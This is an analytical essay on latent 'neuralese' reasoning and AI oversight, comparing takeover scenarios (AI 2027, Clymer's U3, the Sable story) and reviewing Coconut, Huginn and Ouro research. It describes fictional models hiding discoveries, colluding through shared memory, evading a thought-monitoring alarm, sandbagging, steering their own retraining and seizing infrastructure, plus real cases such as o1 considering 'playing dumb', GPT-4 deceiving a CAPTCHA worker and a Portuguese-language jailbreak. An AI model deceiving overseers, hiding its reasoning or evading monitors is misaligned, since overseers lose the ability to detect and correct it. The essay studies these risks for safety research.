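In the other branch, OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 while the model is still reasoning in vectors. The company first locks the shared memory, so copies of Agent-4 have to send one another English messages over Slack. It then brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment, the work of giving models the goals their developers intend. The enlarged team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same detailed questions about its research. The versions can't agree on a story, so their answers contradict one another.

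The team works out from these contradictions that Agent-4 has been hiding major discoveries about how neural networks function so that it can use them to control Agent-5's goals. OpenBrain's leaders then shut Agent-4 down. The deception fails because the copies lose their private channel and then face ordinary cross-examination. This suggests that vector memory matters at least as much to concealment in the story as the latent chain of thought inside each copy. The method might not work on a model that had told fewer lies or had agreed on its answers beforehand.

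Readable reasoning becomes essential at the next stage, when OpenBrain needs a replacement it can trust. For Safer-1, the company goes back to Agent-2's pretraining and removes both the recurrence and the vector memory. It doesn't train the chain of thought to look nice, and it has the text paraphrased to disrupt any hidden messages. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. (One of the notes has Agent-4 helping to train Safer-1, which sits awkwardly with its shutdown in the main text.)

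Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Its goals are still wrong, but any substantial plotting would show up in its reasoning, so OpenBrain can use it safely. Staff can also see in detail how its goals are wrong. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, compare its goals with the Spec and try again. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain has to train many misaligned models before it gets to Safer-2, which has the right goals and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain also increases the share of computing power it uses for alignment training, for example from 1% to 40%, so readable reasoning is only part of the reason it succeeds.

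The company then gives up readable reasoning again. Safer-3 has an advanced design similar to Agent-4's, which Safer-2 can follow but people can't. Safer-3 helps to design Safer-4, which is better than any human in every field by April 2028. If a mistake has slipped through, the staff have no way of finding out. The good ending therefore needs human-readable reasoning for only about four months, from October 2027 to early 2028, but during that time the readable models have to be good enough to do most of the research.

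*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, an online essay from October 2025, argues that models reasoning in text will probably stall before they can automate coding, partly because developers will run out of training data. In that case OpenBrain would have to invent a new design that was both powerful and readable. The essay's evidence is now old. The best model it considered succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours. METR, which made those measurements, has since reported a figure of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March 2026. The essay is still right that the slowdown plan fails if no model with readable reasoning is capable enough.

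### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how the probabilities of the goals and of their concealment combine. All the probabilities are invented, and none is an estimate from AI 2027.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a powerful model acquires adversarial goals, meaning that it is willing to scheme against its developer. If its reasoning is unreadable, the developer fails to detect this 80% of the time. If its reasoning is readable, the developer fails 20% of the time. The chance of concealed scheming then depends on how likely unreadable reasoning is:

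- At 70%, the chance is 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.31.
- At 10%, it is 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.13.

Someone who moves from the first belief about neuralese to the second should therefore cut their estimate of concealed scheming by more than half. Even if models never start reasoning unreadably, the chance of concealed scheming is still 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because people reading the text would still miss some schemes.

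This version assumes that readable reasoning only helps the developer to detect bad goals. In the slowdown ending it also helps OpenBrain to correct them. Suppose that early correction lowers the chance of adversarial goals from 50% to 20% whenever reasoning is readable:

| | Unreadable reasoning 70% likely | Unreadable reasoning 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning helps only with detection | 0.31 | 0.13 |
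| It also helps to correct goals | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Correction barely changes the risk in the first column, because the developer seldom has readable reasoning to work with. In the second column, it removes about two fifths of the remaining risk. The ratio between the risks under the two beliefs about neuralese therefore rises from 2.4 to 3.8. Someone who expects the slowdown branch's method to work has more reason to care whether reasoning stays readable than someone who sees readable reasoning only as an alarm.

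The result is sensitive to the 20% failure rate. If models learned to disguise their text so well that developers missed 60% of the schemes in it, the values in the top row would be 0.37 and 0.31, and it would matter little whether the models reasoned in text or vectors.

### OpenBrain sees the warnings and carries on

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues despite a memo full of warning signs, so the calculation is wrong to treat detection as the end of the danger. Some of the blame that a reader might put on neuralese belongs to competition. At the October vote, DeepCent is two months behind, and the small lead is a reason not to stop. In November, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders now see no reason to stop because they are winning.

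Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a developer who detects scheming keeps using the model half the time. The chance that a scheming model stays in use is then 0.405 if unreadable reasoning is 70% likely and 0.315 if it is 10% likely. The gap has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.09. If the developer always kept using the model, the gap would disappear, and it wouldn't matter whether anyone could read the model's reasoning.

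The slowdown branch suggests how the writers would answer. Once the researchers can prove that Agent-4 has been lying, OpenBrain's leaders shut it down, even though DeepCent is still close behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the proof would have been far more than enough for most people. On this view, competition makes leaders demand better evidence, and readable reasoning can supply it. If developers carry on 50% of the time when the evidence is circumstantial and 20% of the time when they can read the plan, the chances become 0.37 and 0.21, which restores most of the original gap.

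That answer is reasonable, but the branch doesn't fully support it. The committee voted to slow down before the proof arrived, partly because of public pressure. The story never shows what leaders determined to race would do with a transcript of their model's plans.

The slowdown also erases OpenBrain's lead. Its readable model is much slower at research than Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the President forces the other American companies to sell it most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. Without that extra computing power, giving up neuralese might have meant losing to a company that kept it.

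Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a realistic one because the political conditions were too hard to arrange. Even in the good ending they published, he said, the developers can't be very confident that their models are safe.

To address competition, the team later proposed an international agreement under which companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would develop AI slowly and verifiably (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Such an agreement could also protect readable reasoning, since a company would no longer have to fear losing to a rival whose models reasoned faster in vectors.

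## Other published takeover scenarios

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders see warning signs and carry on, partly because they fear losing to China. Competition plays a similar role in Clymer's (2025) *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, which begins in early 2025 with models that can operate computers. Their developer then trains a far more powerful successor, U3, through loops of self-improvement, and U3 quickly automates the company's research. People worry about U3's goals and about how inscrutable its thoughts have become, but commercial and geopolitical competition leads them to ignore most of these worries. U3 develops misaligned goals while appearing cooperative, becomes superintelligent, and covertly takes control of the company's infrastructure.

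U3's unreadable thoughts help to hide its goals, but they are also a warning. Staff know that a model they can't read is doing their research, and a cautious company could have stopped for that reason alone. Readable thoughts would have helped only if the same leaders had taken a written plan more seriously than they took being unable to read the model's thoughts. They might have, since a transcript is harder to dismiss than a general worry about opacity.

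### Sable

The other well-known story published in 2025 is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its protagonist is Sable, a model built by the fictional company Galvanic. The story is undated, but its narrator looks back on 2025, so it is set later.

From the start, Sable speaks English but does most of its reasoning in vectors of 16,384 numbers, because discoveries in late 2024 had begun to show that models became more capable this way. It also has a long-term memory and improves as it runs on more machines in parallel. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs) that share memories and learning. The book compares this to 200,000 brains with a common memory, rather than 200,000 people talking.

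The 200,000 GPUs each produce a hundred vectors a second for sixteen hours (57,600 seconds), which comes to about 1.15 trillion vectors. Yudkowsky and Soares round this down to a trillion and count each vector as one word. A person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think that many words. They add that a vector might hold more meaning than a word, but they don't estimate how much.

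For oversight, the length of each chain matters more than the total. One GPU produces 5.76 million vectors in a row. If each vector depends on the previous one, and each forward pass contains 470 consecutive operations as in Qwen3-235B, Sable can do about 2.7 billion operations in sequence without producing any text. That is about 270,000 times the Aether essay's threshold of 10,000 for neuralese. Sable's long-term memory could extend the chain into the next day.

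Yudkowsky and Soares briefly defend the premise by arguing that vectors make models more capable, so a company that refused to use them would fall behind its competitors. The passage contains no estimate of the size of the advantage and no mention of the training costs that *AI 2027* weighs against it. They also treat competition as decisive, though a company might refuse if the gain were small or if customers and regulators insisted on readable reasoning.

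### What Galvanic can still see

Galvanic can still read Sable's answers, and it uses other AIs to translate a little of the reasoning, imperfectly, into human words. Yudkowsky and Soares list AI supervisors and honeypots among the company's other precautions in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website. A honeypot tests whether a model will misbehave when given a staged opportunity. Galvanic has also trained its models not to escape and has checked about half a dozen safeguards on earlier models.

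One of these safeguards, an alarm, fails because Sable's ideas drift away from those of earlier models as it accumulates thoughts about how to think. The book compares it to an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. Such an alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it would miss someone who thought about storms in terms of electricity and air pressure.

Sable therefore becomes unreadable in two stages. Galvanic's engineers cause the first by choosing vectors. The second happens during the run and stops the alarm from working. A model that reasoned in text could go through something like the second stage, just as a medieval reader might know every word in a physics paper and still not understand it. But the model would probably have to build its new concepts out of old words first, and a weaker AI could study those early passages, whereas Galvanic has only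 partial translations of Sable's vectors.

Sable then realizes that Galvanic will train it again the next day, and it tries to influence that training so that later versions keep its aims. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because the proof would attract too much attention. Both decisions are part of a long plan that Sable makes while Galvanic still controls it, so they depend heavily on unreadable reasoning. If Sable had reasoned in text that honestly recorded its thinking, Galvanic's staff would have had a reasonable chance of finding the plan.

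Later events in the scenario depend much less on Sable's reasoning being unreadable. Copies of Sable outside the company tamper with a smaller model that Galvanic is making from it, and Sable builds specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine. A global pandemic follows. By this stage Galvanic would need good computer security to protect itself, and it would learn little about copies running elsewhere from a readable chain of thought on its own machines.

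### The same story with ordinary tokens

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling explains how AI in Context changed the book's plot for a 40-minute video. In the video, Sable reasons in tokens, runs as many separate copies instead of one large mind, and retrains itself directly. AI in Context made these changes to simplify the story and keep Sable closer to current models. It doesn't consider the book's choices unrealistic, but it thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

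The retelling shows that the plot can work even if Sable doesn't reason in vectors. But a real company would have a chance to read the plan if Sable reasoned in text, so the story needs another reason why nobody does.

The volume of text is one possibility. Suppose the token version also writes 1.15 trillion tokens in sixteen hours, and count each token as one word. A person reading 200 words a minute for eight hours gets through 96,000 words, so Galvanic would need about 12 million people to read everything in one working day.

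AI monitors could read Sable's text with far fewer resources. If a monitor needs a tenth as much computing power per token as Sable, reading all the text as quickly as Sable writes it would take 20,000 GPUs, and reading a random 1% would take 200. Even if only one token in 10,000 belonged to the plot, the full text would contain about 115 million plot tokens and the sample more than a million. These assumptions are invented, but they suggest that volume alone would be unlikely to hide a long plan in plain English. For the plan to go unnoticed, Sable would have to disguise it, or Galvanic would have to use monitors too weak to recognise it or ignore what the monitors found.

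The separate copies in the video would also have to agree on a plan, and if they did so in readable messages, the company could monitor those messages too. In the book, the GPUs share memories, which makes it easier to believe that they all pursue the same plan.

### Would readable reasoning have saved Galvanic?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that readable reasoning is enough to make AI safe. In *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, also on the book's website, they say readable reasoning helps people see warning signs but doesn't give them a way to fix the underlying problem.

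Yudkowsky and Soares point out that warning signs have already appeared in models' written thoughts. OpenAI's o1 considered whether it should "play dumb". GPT-4 wrote that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot while it was persuading a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Companies continued to develop more powerful models after these incidents. They also note that deceptive thoughts can pass through attention and other parts of a model without showing up in its text.

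The text bottleneck limits that last problem for a plan as long as Sable's, provided the words keep their usual meanings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that condition to fail as models improve. Models might invent shorthand, or write notes as hard for people to follow as Einstein's would have been for scientists in 1100. A model could also decide to take whichever action scores highest on certain measures, and so choose one that involves lying to its operators without ever thinking the word "lie". Or it could hand the work to tools or other AIs that nobody monitors.

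Their most important argument is that even if a company froze every model it caught having a suspicious thought, the remaining models would be unlikely to be friendly, because it is much easier to build an AI that looks friendly than one that actually is.

This is more convincing if many of the models were friendly to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 100 models, that 10 of them are friendly, and that its monitors catch 90% of the rest. Nine unfriendly models pass along with the 10 friendly ones, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being friendly. If only one of the 100 is friendly, about 10 unfriendly models pass with it, and the chance falls to 9%. The company would have to catch 99.9% of the unfriendly models to raise it to 91%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect friendly models to be rare, so they put little trust in the ones that pass.

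The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is more hopeful, since OpenBrain uses what it reads in its models' reasoning to correct their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that companies may instead keep training until the warning signs disappear, even though the behaviour continues. OpenBrain doesn't train the chain of thought to look good, which removes the direct pressure on models to disguise their reasoning, but some indirect pressure remains. If a company tries one training method after another until the thoughts look right, it may eventually pick one that produces a well-disguised model. This risk grows with the number of attempts and with how well models can control what they write.

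### If Galvanic had stopped

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what might have happened if Galvanic had monitored Sable more thoroughly. Galvanic might have noticed the danger and aborted the run, but another company with fewer safeguards could then have gone ahead. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they call Galvanic's carelessness one of the story's weakest points. They write that a sufficiently paranoid company would shut Sable down at the first warning signs. It might then try a few other clever plans, see more warnings, and finally give up on building such models until the science had matured.

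Yudkowsky and Soares think that readable reasoning could save a company that was prepared to stop, but that it wouldn't protect everyone else, because the most reckless company determines what gets built. If four companies each had a 90% chance of stopping when they saw clear warnings, and they decided independently, there would be only a 66% chance that all four stopped. But their decisions might not be independent. If one company published a transcript of its model planning an escape, the others would be more likely to stop, and governments might force them to. A record in vectors would persuade outsiders much less.

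*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables, and for devoting an entire part of their book to a fictional AI. The criticism is fair about Sable. The alarm fails because Yudkowsky and Soares decided it would, and someone else could write an equally coherent story in which it works.

A related objection is that the book describes the AI's abilities as deep and the company's safeguards as shallow, so the wording already implies that the AI will win. To apply this distinction to a real company, a reader would need to know which safeguards were shallow before they failed.

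Defenders of the book reply that safeguards have failed unexpectedly before. One of the book's examples is that companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse certain dangerous requests, and in 2024 users found they could get around the training more easily by asking in Portuguese. This supports a narrow version of the Sable story, in which a safeguard developed for one way of expressing an idea doesn't carry over to another. But many other methods of supervision have worked well enough, and developers have corrected many of the failures. The example doesn't show that every safeguard would fail at once against a more capable model, as Galvanic's do in the story.

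In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and understandable plot from among the plausible ones. They don't present it as their most likely forecast. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They evidently think the danger would remain if many details changed, and their doubts about readable text suggest that neuralese is one of those details.

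### When the models keep writing

In Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), models reason in text. In its version of 2024, a forward pass is a snap judgment based on a lot of experience, and some systems get further by having each pass leave written notes for the next. This works less well than people had hoped, because the models get distracted and their notes can degenerate into gibberish, a malfunction that nobody suspects of hiding a message. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer inside "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's name for systems that combine several models and tools.

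In the story, models that pursue the wrong goal in 2024 do so openly, without clever deception. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations stalls to keep its users talking, and its developers change the reward. Deception becomes harder to interpret in 2025, when researchers stage situations in which a model could profit from treachery. Some models lie about dangerous designs or press a button that would kill everyone. In other situations models refuse, and with enough effort researchers can get them to say almost anything, so people find evidence for whatever they already believed. The story contrasts with *AI 2027* because its researchers have readable text and still can't agree about what goals the models have.

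Kokotajlo reviewed these predictions in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said that his "notes to self" were what people now call chain of thought, and that he thought of them by asking what the obvious next step was for models that could predict text. He used a very similar method for *AI 2027*, which he introduced as the long-delayed continuation of the 2021 story.

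His record lends some support to the later forecast, but it is mixed on how changes come about. He correctly expected AI agents around 2025, but in his story they came from combining language models with game-playing systems, with the breakthrough coming in the board game Diplomacy. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong", because developers had instead trained models on mathematics, programming and web research. He also predicted much more AI propaganda than he has seen so far, and expected new chip factories too early. He did get the mechanism right with chain of thought. Neuralese is his prediction of how models will get better at long reasoning, and, as with agents, the improvement could come without the method he expects, which is reasoning in vectors.

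L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* is less relevant to the dispute over hidden reasoning. The scenario, published in three parts on the blog No Set Gauge, follows current trends from 2025 to 2040. AI develops much more slowly than in the other scenarios, and the story assumes that people solve alignment, so it doesn't need a concealed plot to explain its outcome.

| Scenario | How the models reason | When | Reason given in the work | Role in the deception |
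|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Written notes from one forward pass to the next | 2024 | Text lets a model build on its earlier snap judgments | Little; models are mostly too weak for clever deception |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Latent chain of thought and vector memory | March 2027 | Vectors carry more information, and training costs matter less over time | Large until late 2027, then small |
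| Clymer (2025) | Inscrutable internal thoughts | By early 2027, when the two years end | The thoughts belong to a model trained through self-improvement | Helps to hide U3's goals; people notice the opacity but mostly ignore it |
| Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Vectors of 16,384 numbers, with long-term memory | After 2025, no year given | Greater capability and pressure from competitors | Large before Sable escapes, then small |
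| Sable, as retold by AI in Context | Tokens | No year given | Similarity to current models | None from vectors |

### How much the agreement is worth

Three of the takeover scenarios from 2025 include models whose reasoning people can't read. These scenarios come from a small group of people who read each other's work, so they shouldn't be counted as independent forecasts.

Kokotajlo's two scenarios are not independent of each other. Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, also runs the blog Astral Codex Ten, which reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before the book's release and directed readers to L Rudolf L's scenario. None of this shows that one team took the idea of neuralese from another, but the writers had plenty of opportunity to learn what the others expected, and they shared many readers.

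The two scenarios may also have started from the same research. *AI 2027* borrows its diagram of neuralese from Meta's Coconut paper, which is also a likely candidate for the late-2024 discoveries that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. If both teams extrapolated from that paper, a flaw in it would affect both forecasts.

Several stories that include neuralese are stronger evidence that developers will adopt it if the forecasters worked independently. As a rough calculation, suppose someone starts with even odds of adoption, and a careful forecaster is twice as likely to include neuralese in a story if developers are going to adopt it. One such story raises the probability to 67%. Three independent ones raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. If all three forecasters relied entirely on the same paper and conversations, the second and third stories would add nothing and the probability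 would stay at 67%. On these assumptions, the true figure is somewhere in between, and the forecasters' shared background suggests that it is closer to 67%.

Published takeover scenarios are also a biased sample. Writers describing a takeover need a reason why the overseers fail to stop the model, and unreadable reasoning is a convenient one because it keeps staff from discovering the model's plan. Takeover scenarios will therefore include it more often than forecasts in general, even if every writer finds it plausible. Kokotajlo tries to reduce this bias by writing one year at a time without choosing an ending first. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger reason to work towards a particular ending, since their story illustrates an argument the book has already made.

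The stories show that several people who think carefully about AI found the premise believable and could fit it into quite different plots. Their reasons are more informative than the number of stories. *AI 2027* and the Sable story give essentially the same reason, which is that reasoning in vectors will make models better and competition will push companies to use it. Experiments can test whether it makes models better, and the competitive pressure depends on how large the advantage is.

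## The research prototypes behind the assumption

Coconut, the Meta prototype whose diagram appears in *AI 2027*, was an early test of whether a language model reasons better in vectors than in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) found that reasoning in vectors worked better than written reasoning on logic puzzles but worse on school mathematics. The experiments are now almost two years old and used small models even for their time, but later work on latent chains of thought still builds on the method.

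### How Coconut works

Coconut adds a latent mode to an ordinary trained model. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, in which it feeds each final vector back in as the next input. After a fixed number of passes, another marker switches it back, and it writes its answer. Hao and colleagues also tried training a small classifier to determine when the model should switch back, but they kept the fixed number because the two methods worked about equally well.

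An ordinary model has never received its own final vectors as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues trained a model to do this in stages, using problems with written solutions. In one of their examples, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he pays $100 for a cut whenever it reaches 4 inches. The solution for his yearly cost has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300.

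1. The model first learns to write all four steps.
2. Two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes the other three.
3. Four vectors replace the first two steps.
4. Six vectors replace the first three steps.
5. The six vectors stay, the remaining step disappears, and the model goes straight to the answer.

At each stage, Coconut's training scores the model only on the remaining text. The vectors have to help the model predict that text, but they don't have to encode the deleted steps, so a Coconut chain isn't necessarily a translation of an English one.

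### Where Coconut won and lost

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 family of models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, given that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, the model might have to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. ProsQA has more chains of deduction that don't lead to the answer than ProntoQA does.

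| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Training on answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

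Nearly all of the large gain on ProsQA comes from the staged training, which teaches the model to solve the puzzle within its ordinary layers. Pause tokens do nearly as well as vectors, even though a pause token is the same every time and so can't carry a result from one step to the next. GPT-2 also scores 95.5% with nothing in place of the deleted steps.

On GSM8k the vectors do matter, since Coconut scores 10 points higher than pause tokens do. But this is also the test on which written reasoning beats Coconut by almost 9 points. Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem and written reasoning took 0.26, so a developer who cared more about speed than accuracy might still have chosen Coconut.

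Hao and colleagues also investigated why vectors might work better than words. They made the model switch to text after one or two latent steps so they could see the probabilities it gave to different categories. In one puzzle, the most probable category after the first step had a probability of only 0.33. After the second step, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open, whereas a model that reasons in text has to name one path and often gets stuck on it. Keeping several paths open could be a real advantage on harder problems, but it can't be the main reason for the high score on ProsQA, because the versions without vectors scored almost as high.

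The chains were also partly readable. When the researchers converted the first vector in the chain for a mathematics problem into likely words, they often found intermediate numbers from the calculation. This was an easy case, though, because the chain had only six vectors and the problem was at school level.

Larger models gained less. Using one vector for each deleted step raised GSM8k accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B, compared with the same models answering without any reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have already had so much training on language. They think vectors will probably need their own pretraining before they generally beat written reasoning. If so, adding neuralese only in post-training may not be enough, and developers may have to add it in pretraining,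 where it is most expensive.

One successor, CODI, trains the vectors more directly. As *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, a "student" that reasons in vectors learns both to get the right answer and to match the internal activations of a "teacher" that writes out its reasoning. The paper's experiments go up to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which is much larger than GPT-2 but still tiny compared with a frontier model.

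### The cost of a thousand dependent steps

Coconut's training also shows the inefficiency that *AI 2027* gives as the reason companies had held back. A problem with six vectors takes seven forward passes in a row, six to produce the vectors and one for the remaining text. Hao and colleagues call this an obstacle to parallel training, even at this small scale.

Suppose a developer trains a 20-layer model on a document of 1,000 tokens. An ordinary model processes all the tokens together, so it needs 20 layer steps in a row. If every token's final vector feeds into the next token, the model has to process the tokens one at a time, which takes 20,000 steps in a row. The computer then has to work through the same steps in reverse to calculate how to adjust the model.

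Looping the 20 layers four times takes only 80 sequential layer steps. For token 500, the third loop uses the second loop's result for that token and, through attention, what the third loop has computed so far for earlier tokens. All the document's tokens go through the loops in parallel, so those results are ready when needed, and no token has to wait for the previous one to finish.

| Model | Layer steps in a row | Tokens processed in each step | Total calculations (layers × tokens) |
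|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Looped four times | 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Vector fed back at every token | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

Feeding vectors back requires no more arithmetic than ordinary training, but the chips can process only one token at a time. The looped model requires four times as much arithmetic but keeps the chips fully in use.

A developer could fill the idle chips by training on many documents at once, up to a point. The training run for Huginn, the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, used 4,096 GPUs, each working on one stretch of text 4,096 tokens long. If Huginn had fed vectors from token to token, each GPU would have needed 4,096 stretches of text to work on as many tokens at once. The run would then have adjusted the model once every 69 billion tokens or so, which comes to about 12 adjustments over its 800 billion tokens. The real run made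 47,000. Alternatively, the run could have kept the same amount of text per adjustment, with one GPU handling all of it and the other 4,095 idle. GPUs can work efficiently on fewer than 4,096 tokens at a time, so the real choice would be less extreme, but training on more documents at once doesn't remove the problem.

Another remedy is to approximate the chain. The computer guesses all 1,000 vectors, runs the whole document through the model at once, uses the resulting vectors as better guesses, and repeats. Each round makes at least one more vector exact, because the first depends only on known text, the second on the first, and so on. Ten rounds would take 200 layer steps in a row instead of 20,000, but ten times the arithmetic. This works well only if the later vectors become accurate within a few rounds, which requires each to depend little on vectors far back in the chain. A model trained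 this way would therefore get little practice at the long chains of dependent reasoning that the takeover scenarios require.

### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues avoided the problem by looping within each token. In their model, Huginn, the entry layers turn the text so far into vectors, the looped layers start from random noise and repeatedly improve it, and the exit layers convert the result into a prediction. Each loop computes *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), where *R* is the looped block, *e* is the output of the entry layers and *s* is the state being improved. Every loop receives *e* again, so the question isn't lost as the state changes. The random start encourages the loop to reach the same result wherever it begins.

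During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. Most batches used fewer, and a few used many more. This taught Huginn to work with whatever number a user might choose later.

Training on a batch normally requires storing the results of every loop and tracing errors back through all of them. Geiping and colleagues traced errors back through only the last eight loops, so the memory they needed didn't grow with the number of loops. The entry layers still learned from every batch, because their output goes into each loop.

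Getting this to work at scale took three attempts. In the first, the loops mixed the tokens together until the model had the same internal state for every token. The second run seemed to be going well, but its predictions were equally good with 1 loop and with 32, because the model had learned to ignore the incoming state. A different arrangement of the layers' normalisation steps and a much lower learning rate fixed both problems. Small test models had shown almost no sign of these problems, so a larger developer could meet new ones.

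The 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn solves essentially no GSM8k problems with one loop. With 32 loops it solves 35% to 42%, depending on how strict the grading is. It also writes out its working there, so the loops add to a readable chain of thought rather than replacing it. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Huginn needs only about eight loops. On the ARC challenge set, a science test, it needed 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples and about 32 when it contained 25 or more, so it evidently uses the extra loops to process the information in the prompt.

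For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of the same size on the same data but ran its middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved about 9% of the GSM8k problems and the twin about 2%. The gap shows how much looping adds to a model of a given size, but not whether looping is a good use of computing power, since Huginn ran 132 layers for each token and the twin ran eight. Huginn used nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but performed only about as well as the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. Geiping and colleagues had only enough computing time for one full run with an untested mix of data, so a better-prepared run would probably have done better.

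### Ouro

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers at ByteDance, had far more computing power. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, they trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as for Huginn. The smaller Ouro has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, the larger has 2.6 billion in 48, and both loop all of their layers. Training began with eight loops, but the errors jumped and oscillated, so the team cut the number to four.

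Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small component called a gate estimates whether to stop. Zhu and colleagues first rewarded the gate for spreading its choices across different numbers of loops, because otherwise it would have learned to use all four every time. Later loops make better predictions, so they receive more of the training and improve further. The researchers then trained the gate to continue only when another loop reduced the prediction error by a worthwhile amount. With an average of 2.5 loops, the smaller model scored 66% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with a little over 67% with all four.

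| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

These are impressive scores for models with about a third as many parameters. If training computation is estimated as parameters times loops times tokens, the smaller Ouro also used less than half as much as Qwen3-4B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. But the two teams used different data, and Ouro's last stage of pretraining was full of worked questions and answers. The largest gains are on MATH500, the only test in the table that Zhu and colleagues ran with their own evaluation software. After further training to write long chains of thought, the larger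 Ouro solved 50.3% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen3-8B solved 66.7%.

In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that they stored about two bits per parameter with or without looping. In another experiment, models had to evaluate expressions with up to 24 arithmetic operations without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, three layers got 11% right when run once and 92% when looped four times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the looped one, got 35%. Six layers looped twice did no better than the 12-layer model, so the benefit depends on the design.

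The same pattern appears in MMLU. Going from one loop to four raised the smaller Ouro model's score on elementary mathematics from 31% to 79%, but its score on global facts only from 36% to 39%. Looping helps most with multi-step reasoning, which is also what someone reading the chain of thought would want to see.

Zhu and colleagues also argue mathematically that loops can be more efficient than a latent chain. Suppose a model has to find out whether a route connects two points on a map, where the shortest route between any two connected points has at most 64 stages. A latent chain can extend its routes by one stage at a time, which takes about 65 steps. A looped model can join the routes it has already found end to end, so their length doubles with each loop and seven loops are enough. The proof needs vectors that grow with the size of the map, and it lets every token draw on every other.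 In real language models, tokens can only draw on earlier ones, so the result suggests why loops might help but doesn't explain Ouro's scores.

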